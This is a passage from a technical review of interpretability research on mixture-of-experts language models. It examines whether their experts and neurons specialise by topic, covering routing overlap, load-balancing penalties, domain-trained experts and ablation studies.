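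Only six to eleven tokens passed this filter. Tokens that occur in both Chinese medical questions and Python are probably punctuation marks and similar symbols, which may be unusually sensitive to context. If models use such tokens to gather information from earlier text, as Zhang, Lin and Li argue, a word like "brother" might vary much less between domains.

Format also accounts for some of the difference. The table averages the overlaps that Zhou and colleagues report over their six models and four cutoffs for choosing neurons.

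| Samples compared | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|
| Same subject, same format | 61% (generation), 67% (multiple choice) |
| Same subject, different format | 35% |
| Different subject, same format | 15% (generation), 21% (multiple choice) |

Changing the subject matters more than changing the format, but changing the format alone removes almost half of the overlap.

Routing explains only part of these neuron-level results. If each expert's neurons kept the same order of importance in every group, the overlap between groups would be 29% to 49%, about twice the overlap Zhou and colleagues found. Different kinds of text therefore rely on different neurons even inside the same expert, and counting tokens per expert would not reveal this.

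Routing also varied by group. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons important to only one group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts received 40% of the routing for that group and 14% of the routing for other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 27% and 23%. Unlike the neuron overlaps, these figures have no control for vocabulary.

### Experts that every subject uses

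Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the same experts do most of the processing whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each. In three models, the lists for pairs of domains had an average Jaccard index of about 0.87, which for lists of eight means that more than seven experts were the same. They call the shared experts a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles syntax and the structure of reasoning while other experts supply specialist knowledge.

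By default, however, they recorded routing only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model always has to choose a letter at that point, so the high overlap could come from the shared format. Two of the three models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed clear differences in routing when Zhou and colleagues counted every token.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert handles many narrow, unrelated patterns. A layer has far fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert has to handle several. Assigning unrelated kinds to the same expert could reduce interference, because they rarely occur together. They took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, and grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning.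 An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 expected by chance. The result for OLMoE was similar.

Lasy and colleagues assume that an expert specialised by topic would correspond to a single cluster. This is too strict, since a subject like medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. The result still makes it unlikely that a typical expert covers one coherent subject. Explanations based on sparse autoencoder features also predicted routing better than explanations based on tokens, with scores of 0.49 and 0.30. But these features often respond to particular tokens, so the two kinds of explanation partly overlap.

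### How load balancing affects specialisation

Without some correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest barely trained. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives the standard version for $N$ experts:

$$L=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token uses one, and each of four subjects has its own pair of experts. In a batch containing equal amounts of all four subjects, every expert gets the same use, which gives a penalty of 1. In a batch from a single subject, two experts each get half the tokens and the penalty is 4. Training on small batches, which often come from one document or subject, therefore discourages giving each subject its own experts.

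In a theoretical account, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each token's state as $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to the whole batch. In a simplified model, the router minimises the penalty by making $\mu$ add the same amount to every expert's score, so $\mu$ doesn't affect the choice of expert. If a batch has one topic, the topic is part of $\mu$, so the router learns not to use it.

Experiments fit this explanation. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that experts specialised more by domain when the penalty applied to the whole global batch instead of to small parts of it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found more specialisation in a model without the usual penalty than in one with a penalty on each sequence. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), balancing within single sequences forced an almost direct trade-off between specialisation and even use of experts, which eased as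 the scope of balancing widened. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking*, *OpenMoE* balanced load over small batches. Its lack of topic experts may therefore partly reflect its training.

But greater freedom could strengthen token preferences. *ReMoE* (2024) replaced the usual router with one that can vary the number of experts per token. One expert in a middle layer received more than half the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and StackExchange. All three contain a lot of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, so the expert may have specialised in their symbols.

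### Training experts to separate by domain

Developers can also build in a division by topic. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trained copies of a model on different domains, combined them as experts and trained a router. The router didn't always choose the expert trained on the matching domain. It used the mathematics expert more for problems from MATH, but sent GSM8K's school mathematics problems mainly to the code expert and the original Llama 2 model. The match was closer in *Self-MoE* (2024), where knowledge questions went mostly to the knowledge expert and programming tasks to the coding expert.

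*EMO* (2026) uses documents instead of labels, since most of a document's tokens come from one domain. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Commas in a chemistry paper and a novel can then go to different experts simply because of where they appear. Topic-based routing in such a model shows that the training method worked, but it is little evidence of how experts divide work in models trained without it.

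### What removing experts shows

Removing an expert shows whether the model depends on it, but may not show what it specialises in. Under either rule, removing the expert in the digit example would probably harm arithmetic more than stories, as would removing the hypothetical neuron that marks numbers.

Many experts also seem to be dispensable. Zhou and colleagues report that a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts removed kept about 77% of its original performance and lost more on question answering than on generation.

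Their own ablations removed neurons across all the experts. Zeroing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to at most 0.4% in all six models, and zeroing the top 10% for mathematics reduced GSM8K scores to at most 1.1%. Removing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 percentage points.

This shows that the selected neurons matter, but not that they are specialised. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, so a model that could no longer program may also have been unable to write a sentence. The removed sets included neurons important to several domains. The selection score also favours neurons with large outputs, and a random control set contains few of these. Removing only the neurons exclusive to each domain, and testing every model on every domain, would show whether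 there is a double dissociation.

### Models without built-in experts

Routing results carry over poorly to ordinary transformers, which have no router and no penalty for uneven use of experts. Mixtral's lack of topic experts could result from its design and training, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary model's neurons are unspecialised. Topic experts in a model like *EMO* also don't show that an ordinary model would develop them.

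The findings about neurons inside experts are more relevant, because each expert is a feed-forward network. Ordinary models also provide some direct evidence that context matters. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tested a gate that predicts which tokens need a feed-forward layer's full nonlinear computation. In layer 23, the gate had an AUROC of 0.605 using only what the model added to the token's state from context, and 0.609 using the whole state. Token identity therefore added almost nothing, although both scores are only modestly better than guessing.

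Researchers could make the same-token comparison without a router. They could record how an ordinary model's neurons activate on commas in mathematics, code and stories, or group those neurons into experts afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did with T5. To isolate the effect of topic, they would also need to match the format and the next token, which none of the cross-domain comparisons above has done.
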